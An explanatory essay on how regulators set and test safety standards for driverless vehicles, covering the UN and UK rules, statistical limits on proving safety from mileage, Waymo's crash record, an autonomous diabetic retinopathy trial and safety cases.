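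A checklist of behaviours has the opposite weakness, because a car could slow down for parked vans and still brake too late when a child appeared. Requiring both approaches would be sensible, but the proposed wording only allows them to be combined. Two manufacturers could each claim to match a competent and careful driver but mean different things by it, and the approval authority would have to notice the difference.

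Some national authorities are more specific. For automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering defining a competent and careful driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. In Britain, the agency that runs driving tests has worked with the vehicle certification agency to adapt its examiners' framework to automated vehicles. The UK government also mentions an operator that compares its system with an ideal driver who never gets tired or distracted.

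The wording of the UN standard is settled, but the regulation that contains it, No. 185, is not yet in force. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, countries that are party to the underlying agreement have six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. The guidance is further behind. The forum plans to consider it in November 2026 and possibly adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs lists a version dated 13 November, so the wording on the two approaches could still change.

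### Britain's draft safety principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that combine two kinds of standard. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads are safer than they would be without these vehicles. The second aim is a positive risk balance.

The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain, had proposed three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. People who responded to their consultation agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much safer, so the Commissions left the choice to ministers. In June 2026 the UK government proposed the careful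 and competent level as a minimum, in a draft with ten principles. Vehicles should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone
7. interact safely with other road users, especially those most at risk
8. interact safely with the emergency services
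9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. take account of the territory where they operate.

Under the tenth principle, any comparison with human drivers should use data from similar places and circumstances, and from British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. A company therefore couldn't satisfy the principle by showing that its vehicles are safer than the average driver in Arizona.

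The sixth principle includes avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". That would probably rule out the invented fleet without the sensor, because cyclist deaths rise by half, even though deaths among everyone else fall by three quarters. But "disproportionate" implies that some increases are acceptable, and the draft doesn't say how large they can be. The consultation paper is stricter, saying that an overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. If ministers mean that, they could delete "disproportionate".

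Some people suggested a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The government declined because early British fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results, accident rates vary between types of road, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions reliably. Collision figures also arrive after the decision to authorise a vehicle. These are good reasons not to make a number the test for authorisation, but weaker reasons to have no number at all, because the minister must also report every year on whether the vehicles are meeting the Act's two aims, and without a figure it will be hard to say that they have failed.

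The government chose to test how vehicles behave. It reasons that if each vehicle behaves as careful and competent drivers do, the vehicles will collectively be as safe as those drivers, and the roads will be safer. This inference is plausible for people, because a learner who handles a roundabout well can be trusted not to mistake a cyclist with a trailer for a roadside object. A driving test assumes such abilities, but a machine may lack one of them and still pass, so examiners also need to test for mistakes that hardly any human would make.

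The British text was still a draft when the consultation closed on 9 September 2026, the date given in the UK government's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026).

### The cost of waiting

A stricter safety standard can lead to more deaths if it keeps cars that are safer than human drivers off the road. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued this in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a report for RAND, an American research institute. They modelled road deaths in the United States under policies that allowed automated cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. The 10% policy saved the most lives in nearly all the modelled futures, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands.

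This result arises because slightly safer cars save some lives at once, and early use gives engineers experience that helps them improve the cars. Waiting for a 75% or 90% improvement gives up both benefits.

In the invented city, cars 10% safer than the average driver would kill 36 people a year instead of 40. If the authority waited ten years for cars that were 75% safer, it would forgo the 40 lives the earlier cars would have saved. If the earlier cars would have become 75% safer by then anyway, waiting would gain nothing. But if an early launch reduced the pressure on the company to improve its cars, and they never got safer, they would still kill 36 people a year from the eleventh year on, compared with 10 if the authority had waited. Waiting would then make up for the 40 lost lives in less than two years. The argument for an early start therefore depends on the cars continuing to improve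 after launch. That is plausible, but an authority can't assume it, so it could make improvement a condition of the permit.

The model also assumes the authority knows that the cars are 10% safer. With little evidence, cars that seem 10% safer may be 20% more dangerous, in which case they would kill 48 people a year in the city. The best reply is that the first fleet doesn't have to do all the city's driving. If it does 1%, a mistake of that size would cause about one extra death every twelve years, and the company would learn from the results in the meantime.

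The UK government argues similarly against a standard higher than "careful and competent". It expects that a higher standard would add to the UN requirements and delay the vehicles, along with their safety benefits. Industry respondents also told the government that nobody had defined a higher standard or found a way to measure one. When it asked for examples of better-than-careful driving, many answers described what careful drivers already do. One respondent worried that a very cautious car would make human drivers aggressive.

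Several other respondents thought the careful and competent level was too low, given what the machines might be capable of. This is a fair objection to keeping that level permanently. A car that can monitor every direction at once should eventually drive better than a good human driver, and the reasonably practicable standard would require it to do so as soon as the improvement was affordable.

### The objection to averages

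Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, object to judging automated vehicles by net harm alone. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* and related papers, they argue that a good average can hide negligent driving by a computer and a transfer of risk to vulnerable people. They accept that fleet totals are useful for judging safety in the long run, but think they are weak support for a decision to launch, when there is little driving to count.

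*A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2023) proposes asking, after each harmful crash that an automated vehicle causes, whether an attentive and unimpaired human driver would have avoided it. If so, the company would be liable for negligence, as the human would have been. A motorist who runs a red light and kills someone can't defend himself by showing that he drove safely for the previous twenty years. On this view, a company whose automated taxi runs the light shouldn't be able to defend itself by citing the safety record of the rest of its fleet.

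Machines make different mistakes from people. Suppose a fleet avoids 30 fatal crashes that people would have caused, and causes 10 that an attentive person would have avoided. Koopman and Widen would hold the company liable for the 10 and give it no credit for the 30. Human drivers don't get credit for the crashes they avoid either, though the rule may seem harsh for a company whose fleet has prevented 20 fatal crashes on balance. Liability gives the company a reason to prevent similar crashes without taking the fleet off the road.

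Kalra and Groves model when to allow the cars, while the reasonable-driver rule covers what a company owes after a crash, so much of the disagreement between them disappears and an authority could follow both. The British draft allows for something similar, since the government suggests that its list of behaviours could also help ministers judge individual collisions and decide on sanctions.

The two sides disagree more seriously about shifted risk. Defenders of the total can point out that refusing the invented fleet would save 4 cyclists a year but lead to the deaths of 24 pedestrians and people in cars. This is a powerful argument if those are the only options, but Koopman and Widen's side can reply that there are usually others. In the city, a £2 million sensor would save the cyclists as well, and a regulator who looked only at the total would not have asked for it.

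If no such sensor existed, the authority could keep the cars off roads with many cyclists until one did. If that were impossible too, it would be hard to justify losing 24 people to spare 4. The authority would still owe the cyclists something for the added danger, such as separate lanes at the company's expense.

### How much safer the public wants machines to be

Surveys suggest that many people want self-driving cars to be safer than any of the driving standards requires. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked people in China what levels of traffic risk they would accept. Respondents would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. In the invented city, that means 8 to 10 deaths a year, compared with 15 if everyone drove carefully and competently.

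Part of the reason may be that people overrate their own driving. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) investigated this among Americans in *How safe is safe enough? Psychological mechanisms underlying extreme safety demands for self-driving cars*. Someone who believes she drives better than most people will regard a car that is slightly safer than the average driver as less safe than her own driving, even if she is wrong about how well she drives. Her demand for a safer car then rests partly on that mistake, and a regulator has less reason to write it into a standard.

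British evidence is more mixed. When an earlier government proposed the "competent and careful" standard, 56% of respondents to its consultation supported it and 39% opposed it, though people who answer consultations are not a representative sample. Some critics wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one. Support was moderate in six workshops that the transport department later commissioned in three places. Participants found "competent and careful" somewhat ambiguous and accepted it more readily once they understood that it meant better than the average driver. Several liked using the advanced driving test as the benchmark.

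The UK government reports that the research group DG Cities found safety was not a priority for many people it surveyed, but that raising the standard above "careful and competent" could significantly increase support. A higher standard might therefore save lives by persuading more people to use self-driving cars, but it might also lead to more deaths by delaying their introduction. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

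Most of these people had never ridden in the cars they were judging, and they may become less demanding with experience. Passengers can show that they accept the risk by booking a ride, but a taxi service's popularity is poor evidence of what cyclists on the same streets would accept.

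## What operating records and trials can prove

Once an authority has chosen a standard, the most direct way to find out whether a machine meets it is to let the machine operate and count the harm it causes. The rarer the harm, the longer this takes. A few weeks of driving can establish how often a self-driving taxi scratches a bumper, but a fleet may drive for years before there is enough data to establish how often it kills someone.

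### The zero-event rule

Suppose a fleet drives *t* miles and nobody dies. If deaths happen independently of one another, at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance of such a record is

P(no deaths) = e^(−*rt*)

A fleet that is no safer than human drivers can therefore have a clean record by luck. To claim with confidence *C* that the true rate is below *r*, the company has to drive so far that a fleet with rate *r* would have a chance of at most 1 − *C* of getting there without a death. That gives

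*t* ≥ −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, so the fleet has to drive, without killing anyone, a distance over which human drivers would kill three people on average.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock did this calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report. Their benchmark was the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about twelve and a half years. If anyone dies during the test, the distance grows:

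| Deaths in the test | Deaths expected at the benchmark rate | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 711 million |

The company has to set the mileage and the maximum number of deaths for a pass before the test starts. If it plans for 275 million miles, extends the test to 435 million after one death, and extends it again to 578 million after a second, it gives itself three chances to pass. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would then pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

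The rule also assumes that the rate stays constant, which requires the same software and the same kinds of road. An authority can learn little about driving in snow from a hundred million miles on dry streets.

### Small improvements and very rare failures

A self-driving fleet that is only a little safer than human drivers will still cause some deaths during any long test, so the company has to show that the fleet caused fewer than human drivers would have. Suppose human drivers would cause *n* deaths over the test distance, and the fleet's true rate is 20% lower. The fleet will cause about 0.8*n* deaths, but chance typically moves that count up or down by about its square root. For 95% confidence, the gap of 0.2*n* has to be at least 1.645 × √(0.8*n*), so *n* must be about 54. Human drivers would cause that many deaths in about 5 billion miles, so the test has to be that long.

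Even then the company has only a 50% chance of passing, because half the time its results will be worse than average. For an 80% chance, *n* must be about 124, which requires 11 billion miles of driving, the figure Kalra and Paddock give. Their test fleet would take 500 years to drive that far.

The gap between expected and actual deaths grows in proportion to the distance driven, but random variation grows only with the square root of that distance, so halving the improvement more than quadruples the miles needed to detect it. This is a problem for the RAND argument that authorities should allow self-driving cars as soon as they are 10% safer than the average driver. Showing a 10% reduction in deaths in this way would take about 50 billion miles, and no company could drive that far before its cars were in wide use.

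Testing for very rare failures takes even longer. The aviation limit for a single catastrophic failure is one in a billion flight hours. By the zero-event rule, engineers would need 3 billion hours without a failure to show that a system meets it, which is about 340,000 years for one aircraft or 340 years for a thousand flying continuously. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, at NASA, concluded in 1993 that nobody can measure the reliability of life-critical software at this level. Having separate teams write several versions of a program and combining the outputs by vote doesn't avoid this problem, because the reliability calculation then depends on the versions failing independently. Experiments have shown that separate teams make some of the same mistakes, and confirming independence at such low rates would take just as much testing.

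Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year from a different direction. Suppose that engineers start with no idea of the failure rate and treat all values as equally plausible. After *t* hours without a failure, the probability that the system survives another *s* hours is

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

If all we know about a program is that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of running for 1,000 more and about one chance in a million of lasting a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers usually know more than this, such as how simple a system's design is. Any confidence beyond the test period has to come from that knowledge, so developers also need simulation and a structured argument.

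Road deaths are common by comparison. At 25 miles an hour, the American benchmark is about one death in every 3.7 million hours. Unlike the makers of a flight computer, the operator of a large taxi fleet may therefore be able to collect enough operating hours to show whether its system is safe enough.

### Waymo's record

Only Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, has published enough mileage to try to show from its operating record that its cars are safe. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Waymo's safety page still had these figures in late November.

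Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes (94.8% before rounding) with a serious injury or a death, a reduction of 55. This implies about 58 expected crashes (55 ÷ 0.948) and 3 actual ones. The same calculation gives the counts in the next two rows of this table, and Waymo publishes the counts in the last three.

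| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| An injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| An injury, involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Because three is a small count, a fleet with a somewhat higher true rate could have had only three serious crashes by luck. The usual 95% interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8. (It leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit is a little higher than the 7.8 in the earlier table.) Since 8.8 is about 15% of 58, the reduction is at least about 85% if the benchmark is exact. It isn't, but it would have to be more than six times too high for this result to be compatible with no improvement.

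The uncertainty in these figures comes almost entirely from the smaller of the two groups, Waymo's, and depends on how many crashes Waymo has had and how large the difference between the groups is, not on Waymo's share of national traffic. It is therefore a misunderstanding to object that Waymo's mileage is marginal next to the three trillion miles that Americans drive each year, as Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) does in repeating the objection.

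A better objection is that the count of 3 may be too low. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report records an incapacitating injury or a death, and if it can't get the report in time, it marks the crash "unknown". The December 2025 edition of Waymo's page, at 170.7 million miles, also implies 3 serious crashes, against 38 expected. So the count did not rise over another 100 million miles, in which human drivers would have had about 20 serious crashes.

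That could be luck. At its earlier rate the fleet would have averaged 1.6 more serious crashes, which leaves a one in five chance of having none. But in June 2026 a speeding SUV hit a stationary Waymo car in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, and an ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries, according to the federal crash report in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The published rates for Phoenix imply one serious crash as of December and still one as of June, so Waymo probably hasn't counted this collision. The police may have rated the injury as less severe, or their report may not have arrived. If ten such crashes were missing, the true count would be 13, with an upper limit of 22, and the reduction would still be at least about 60%. The headline figure is therefore less certain than it looks, but the data still support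 the conclusion that Waymo has fewer serious crashes than average drivers.

### Why deaths are harder to settle

By late August 2026, driverless Waymo cars had been involved in three fatal collisions, and none was considered the Waymo's fault, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*. In a pile-up in San Francisco in January 2025, a human driver ran into the back of an empty Waymo car standing in traffic (NBC Bay Area). In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, someone struck a Waymo car from behind as it slowed to turn into a parking lot (Boing Boing, 2025).

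The third was apparently a collision in Dallas in August 2026. An SUV hit a man who had walked into the road and knocked him into the opposite lane. Police said a Waymo car then hit him, but the company said he struck the car's left rear as it slowed to about 5 miles an hour (CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*).

Waymo's count should include these deaths even though other people caused them. The human benchmark also includes drivers whom somebody else hit, so excluding such cases only for Waymo would make the comparison unfair.

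The first two collisions fall within the 271.3 million miles. On Kalra and Paddock's benchmark, a fleet with two deaths needs 578 million miles, and Waymo has driven less than half that distance. The comparison is different with a local benchmark. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on ordinary streets in the areas where Waymo operated, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than the national one partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash and partly because it leaves out freeways, which are safer per mile.

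At that rate, human drivers would have been in 6.0 fatal crashes over the distance Waymo drove. Waymo was in two, and a fleet with two can show that it is involved in fewer fatal crashes than average only if human drivers would have been in at least 6.3, so Waymo was just short. It drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it may have driven far enough by now, unless it has been in more fatal crashes. But reaching that distance would show only that its rate is lower, not by how much. On the June figures, the 95% interval runs from 96% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to 20% more.

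Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and reports them only together with serious injuries. That is reasonable, because a car that turned serious injuries into deaths would look safer if serious injuries were counted alone. Still, a large reduction in injuries doesn't guarantee an equal reduction in deaths. Many people die in high-speed crashes on freeways, which these figures exclude. California recently barred Waymo from its freeways after a series of incidents (CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*).

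### Whether the comparison is fair

Waymo reports almost every contact its cars make, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. Infobae found 797 Waymo crashes in six months of federal records, but in 41% of the company's reported collisions between vehicles or with objects, the vehicles' speed changed by less than one mile an hour. People rarely report such minor collisions to the police, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator, estimates that drivers also fail to report 32% of crashes in which somebody is hurt.

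Waymo therefore raises the human injury-crash rate by almost half (1 ÷ 0.68 = 1.47) to allow for the missing 32%. The correction is a national estimate and may be wrong for any one city. Without it, the human figure would be about 700 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably make its cars look slightly worse than they should.

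A second mistake is to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. American drivers have 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles crash per million miles, because most crashes involve two vehicles. A fleet's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so it should be compared with the 3.3. Comparing it with the 1.9 makes the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

Teoh and colleagues handled the reporting problem by reading the crash reports. They reduced 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that happened off public roads, were not really crashes, or happened while a person was driving. They judged that "a reasonable person" would or might have reported 22% of the remaining 736 to the police.

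Of these crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered 50 million miles. Their rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06, with an interval of 60% to 75% for the reduction. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. In 54 of the 64 cases, the researchers did not consider the Waymo car the main cause. These judgements are subjective, but at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each one, and they counted doubtful cases against the Waymo cars.

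The two analyses agree on the direction but differ sharply on San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35% in all crashes and Waymo claims 90% for those with injuries. Part of the reason is that they count different things. But their benchmarks are also very far apart:

| City | Human injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's benchmark | The same, Teoh and colleagues | Ratio |
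|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 | 1.4 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 1.42 | 2.3 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 | 5.3 |

Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains almost all of the difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but only a small part of it in San Francisco. Waymo also weights its benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most, because busy streets have more crashes, while Teoh and colleagues averaged over an urban area that includes Oakland and the suburbs. Waymo is right to adjust for this, but the size of the adjustment comes from its own model. A cautious authority might rely more on Phoenix and Los Angeles, where Waymo reports 71% and 65% fewer injury crashes.

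Empty cars also make the injury figures harder to interpret. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 crashed Waymo cars, so those cars had no occupants to injure. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside, and that airbag crashes are down by as much as injury crashes, even though airbags still deploy in an empty car. That is a good answer about how the cars drive, but it doesn't show the benefit per trip. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the company's miles in California now carry no passenger. If half of all its miles were empty, 82% fewer injury crashes per mile would be 64% fewer per mile with a passenger. Human taxis drive empty too, so a comparison with them would be more favorable to Waymo than one with private cars.

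Waymo's cars have an injury-crash rate 82% lower than human drivers, so they would have to drive more than five miles for each human mile they replaced before the service caused more injury crashes overall. Waymo somewhat understates its case when it says that driving would have to increase by more than 80%.

### Average drivers in average cars

Streetsblog USA (2026) objected that the average human driver is far too low a bar. Teoh and colleagues make a milder point, that a fleet isn't "safe" just because it has a lower crash rate than human drivers. According to Infobae, other critics say that comparing a new car full of sensors with human-driven cars, some of them old, mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works.

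One kind of evidence against the point about braking is where the improvement occurs. Emergency braking mostly prevents a car from running into the one ahead, but Waymo's largest reduction in injuries is in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 15 compared to an expected 404.

The second, by Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) at the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, is a study of insurance claims. Over 25.3 million driverless miles, people made 9 claims against Waymo for property damage and 2 for injury. At the rates for human drivers, there would have been about 78 and 26, so Waymo had 88% and 92% fewer. Compared with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment, Waymo still had 86% and 90% fewer claims.

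Another advantage of claims is that insurers define them the same way for everyone, and people usually claim against the party they think is responsible. But claims can arrive years after a crash, and there were only two. The upper limit for a count of two is 7.2, so the reduction in injury claims could be as small as 72%.

Nobody has measured how far careful and competent drivers travel, so no one can calculate their crash rate directly. If they had only a third as many serious crashes as the average, they would have had about 19 over Waymo's distance, more than twice Waymo's upper limit of 8.8. The record therefore probably also meets the stricter standard for serious injuries, but it is not yet enough to show this for deaths.

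The evidence for cyclists is more limited. Teoh and colleagues found 3 crashes between driverless Waymo cars and bicycles, a rate 19% higher than for human drivers, with an interval from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Waymo's later and larger count is much more favourable, with 9 injury crashes against a benchmark of 65. However, about 66 million of the miles added since the end of 2024 were in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the size of the benchmark is most uncertain.

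### Who did the counting

Most of this evidence comes from Waymo. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo staff, published a peer-reviewed study of the company's first 56.7 million miles in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Waymo's benchmark rate implies 12 or 13 serious crashes over that distance, so an 85% reduction would mean about 2 occurred. With counts this small, we can be confident only that the reduction was at least about 40%. Data from later miles have therefore strengthened the evidence considerably.

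In response to suspicion, Waymo says that the law requires it to report its crashes, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, praised the methods and the consistency between cities in a statement that Waymo (2026) published. But even Teoh and colleagues had to get the mileage from Waymo, because no national rule requires companies to report it. If a company overstated its miles by 10%, its crash rate would look 9% lower. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said that the federal data are not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Other companies don't publish comparable mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

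### New cities and new software

Early results from a new city, good or bad, mean very little. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, based on two crashes in about half a million miles. By June 2026, after 21 million miles there, Waymo reported 84% fewer injury crashes. In Atlanta, Waymo reported that its cars had no serious crashes in their first 5.4 million miles. Human drivers would have averaged 1.2 over that distance, but they would also have had none about 30% of the time.

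None of the five cities gets much snow, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The record is therefore weak evidence of how the cars will perform in Denver, where Waymo plans to open to the public before the end of 2026.

Waymo also pools data from every version of its software, which strictly breaks the assumption of a constant rate. It argues that smaller samples would have less statistical power and that recent miles dominate the total. Subtracting the December totals from the June ones gives a rough check on the newer software. Over the added miles, nearly all from the first half of 2026, there were 61 injury crashes against 358 expected, and 32 airbag crashes against 159 expected. Those reductions of 83% and 80% are much the same as before, so there is no sign that the newer software is worse. But a serious fault in an update released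 last week would not yet show in these numbers.

Crash counts miss some failures. Boing Boing notes that Waymo leaves out collisions in which its car influenced other drivers but was not hit, and that reporters in Arizona found at least one. The exclusion is fair for the comparison with human drivers, since police data leave out such vehicles too, but it also leaves out a kind of harm that a hesitant machine might cause more often than people do. In Austin, the school district reported that several Waymo cars passed school buses while children were getting on or off. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining one such incident from January 2026 in which nobody crashed. A fleet could put children at risk in this way for months without injuring anyone.

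Philip Koopman warns that dashboards of totals can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures, Infobae reports. Waymo partly agrees, saying that its operating record checks its safety process after the fact but doesn't establish that the cars are "safe enough". It uses its safety case to show that.

### A trial with the pass mark fixed in advance

Analysts of an operating record can choose their comparisons after seeing the data. Waymo limits this by publishing its benchmarks and methods, and says it waits until it has enough miles for a significant result to be possible. Yet its December page left out Atlanta because the results there were "not yet statistically significant". Waiting for enough miles does no harm, but waiting for a significant result may keep a city where a company's cars are doing badly off the page longer than one where they are doing well.

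Clinical trials fix the sample, the outcome and the pass mark beforehand. IDx-DR is software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels that can cause blindness. It decides whether to refer a patient to an eye specialist without a doctor interpreting the images. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary-care sites. The developers locked the software before the trial, and an independent reading centre supplied the correct answers from more detailed images. To pass, the software had to find at least 85% of patients with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and clear at least 82.5% of the rest (its specificity).

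| | Patients with the disease | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| Number analysed | 198 | 621 |
| Correct results | 173 (87.4%) | 556 (89.5%) |
| Wrong results | 25 | 65 |

It passed both tests, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in April 2018. But it passed the sensitivity test by a thin margin, and the 95% interval starts at about 82%, so the true figure could be below the pass mark. The trial also left out 81 of the 900 people, some because their images or reference results were incomplete.

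A trial of 900 patients was enough because the disease was common and the software's errors were fairly frequent, but it could not have measured a rare harm. If none of the 819 patients had suffered a particular injury, the zero-event rule would show only that the injury rate was below 1 in 273, or about 3,660 per million.

The trial also did not compare the software with what would happen without it. Many people with diabetes never have the eye examination they need. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young patients to either an autonomous examination at their diabetes clinic or the usual referral. Everyone in the first group completed an examination within six months, compared with 22% in the second. Software that misses one case in eight may still find far more disease than specialists do, because most patients never see a specialist.

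Regulators have permitted autonomous diagnosis one task at a time. The FDA has cleared two other systems for the same disease, EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022, for use with particular cameras. In the European Union, ChestLink was certified in 2022 to issue reports on chest X-rays in which it finds nothing abnormal. Each permission covers a stated finding in a stated group of patients. IDx-DR is not permitted to diagnose glaucoma, so a patient whose photograph shows signs of glaucoma can still get a negative result, which is correct for the only disease the software looks for.

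## The safety case and the 2026 United Nations rules for driverless vehicles

A company about to launch its first driverless shuttle has no operating record to show the authority, and it can't get one without permission to operate. A few months with a safety driver on board would reveal little about rare crashes. The authority therefore has to rely partly on an argument for expecting crashes to be rare. A safety case puts that argument and its evidence in writing so that someone outside the project can check them.

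### A safety case for a shuttle

Suppose the shuttle runs between a railway station and a hospital three kilometres away. The company starts with the top claim that the shuttle is at least as safe as a competent and careful bus driver on this route, in daylight, without snow or fog, and at up to 25 kilometres an hour. The company specifies the place, conditions, speed and benchmark because nobody could test a claim that the shuttle is simply "safe".

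The company then divides the top claim into smaller ones that it can test.

| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The shuttle can stop for anyone who steps into its path | Calculated stopping distances, 500 stops on a test track, simulated encounters |
| 2. If a part fails, the shuttle still comes to a safe stop | Tests in which engineers disconnect sensors, brakes and computers one at a time |
| 3. The shuttle does not run outside its operating limits | Tests of the map boundary and the fog sensor |
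| 4. The company will notice and fix problems in service | Staff rosters, reporting procedures, a rehearsed emergency |

The safety case also needs an argument that these four subclaims are enough to establish the top claim. Here the argument is that engineers walked the route, listed every hazard they could think of, and assigned each one to a subclaim. If they forgot that ambulances leave the hospital at speed, the top claim could be false even though all four subclaims are true.

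Doubts about the subclaims also add up. If an assessor is 95% sure of each one, she can be at most 95% sure that all four are true, and perhaps only 80%.

The first subclaim seems well supported. At 25 kilometres an hour, the shuttle travels 2.1 metres in the 0.3 seconds it takes to react and another 6.0 metres while braking at 4 metres per second squared, so it stops in 8.1 metres. Visibility on the route is worst at the hospital gate, where a hedge hides pedestrians until the shuttle is 10 metres away. All 500 test stops were consistent with the calculation.

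The assessor then points out that the company ran every test on clean tarmac, but there is a row of plane trees beside the gate. On wet leaves the shuttle might brake only half as hard. It would then need 14.1 metres to stop, and would hit the pedestrian at almost 15 kilometres an hour. The test results are still correct, but they don't show that the subclaim holds in November.

Limiting the shuttle to 15 kilometres an hour near the gate is a better repair than promising to sweep the road, which would make the subclaim depend on a contractor turning up. At that speed the shuttle would stop in 5.6 metres on wet leaves, and just within 10 metres even if the leaves halved its braking again. The company has to add tests on wet leaves to the evidence and the lower speed to the top claim. It also has to check whether the lower speed creates a new hazard, such as impatient drivers overtaking at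 the gate.

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2015) base the whole method of *Eliminative Argumentation* on this kind of attack. They propose that confidence in a claim should grow as people raise specific reasons to doubt it and then remove them. On this view, most of the 500 stops on clean tarmac add very little confidence, because stops after the first few dozen remove no new doubt.

### What the United Nations rules require

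On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the same set of requirements under two treaties, as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Both apply from SAE level 3 upwards. No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), so the shuttle would need to comply with it in a country that applies the regulation. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's briefing, gives the fullest summary of the requirements (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026).

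The manufacturer must have a safety management system, meaning processes for finding hazards, deciding who deals with them and checking that they have done so. Auditors examine these processes separately from the vehicle. Nobody can test everything a complex system might do, so the authority judges the vehicle partly by how carefully the company works. The duties extend to suppliers and software developers, since a serious fault may be in a part that the manufacturer bought.

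It is easier for auditors to check that a process exists than to check that it works. The guidance that will accompany the rules may make this problem worse. In July 2026, a working group discussed replacing a reference to "effective communication channels" with one to the existence of channels, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Under another proposal, auditors would no longer expect companies to develop their staff's competence through structured training, and would instead check whether training plans exist and are up to date. A company could meet that requirement even if its staff didn't follow the plan.

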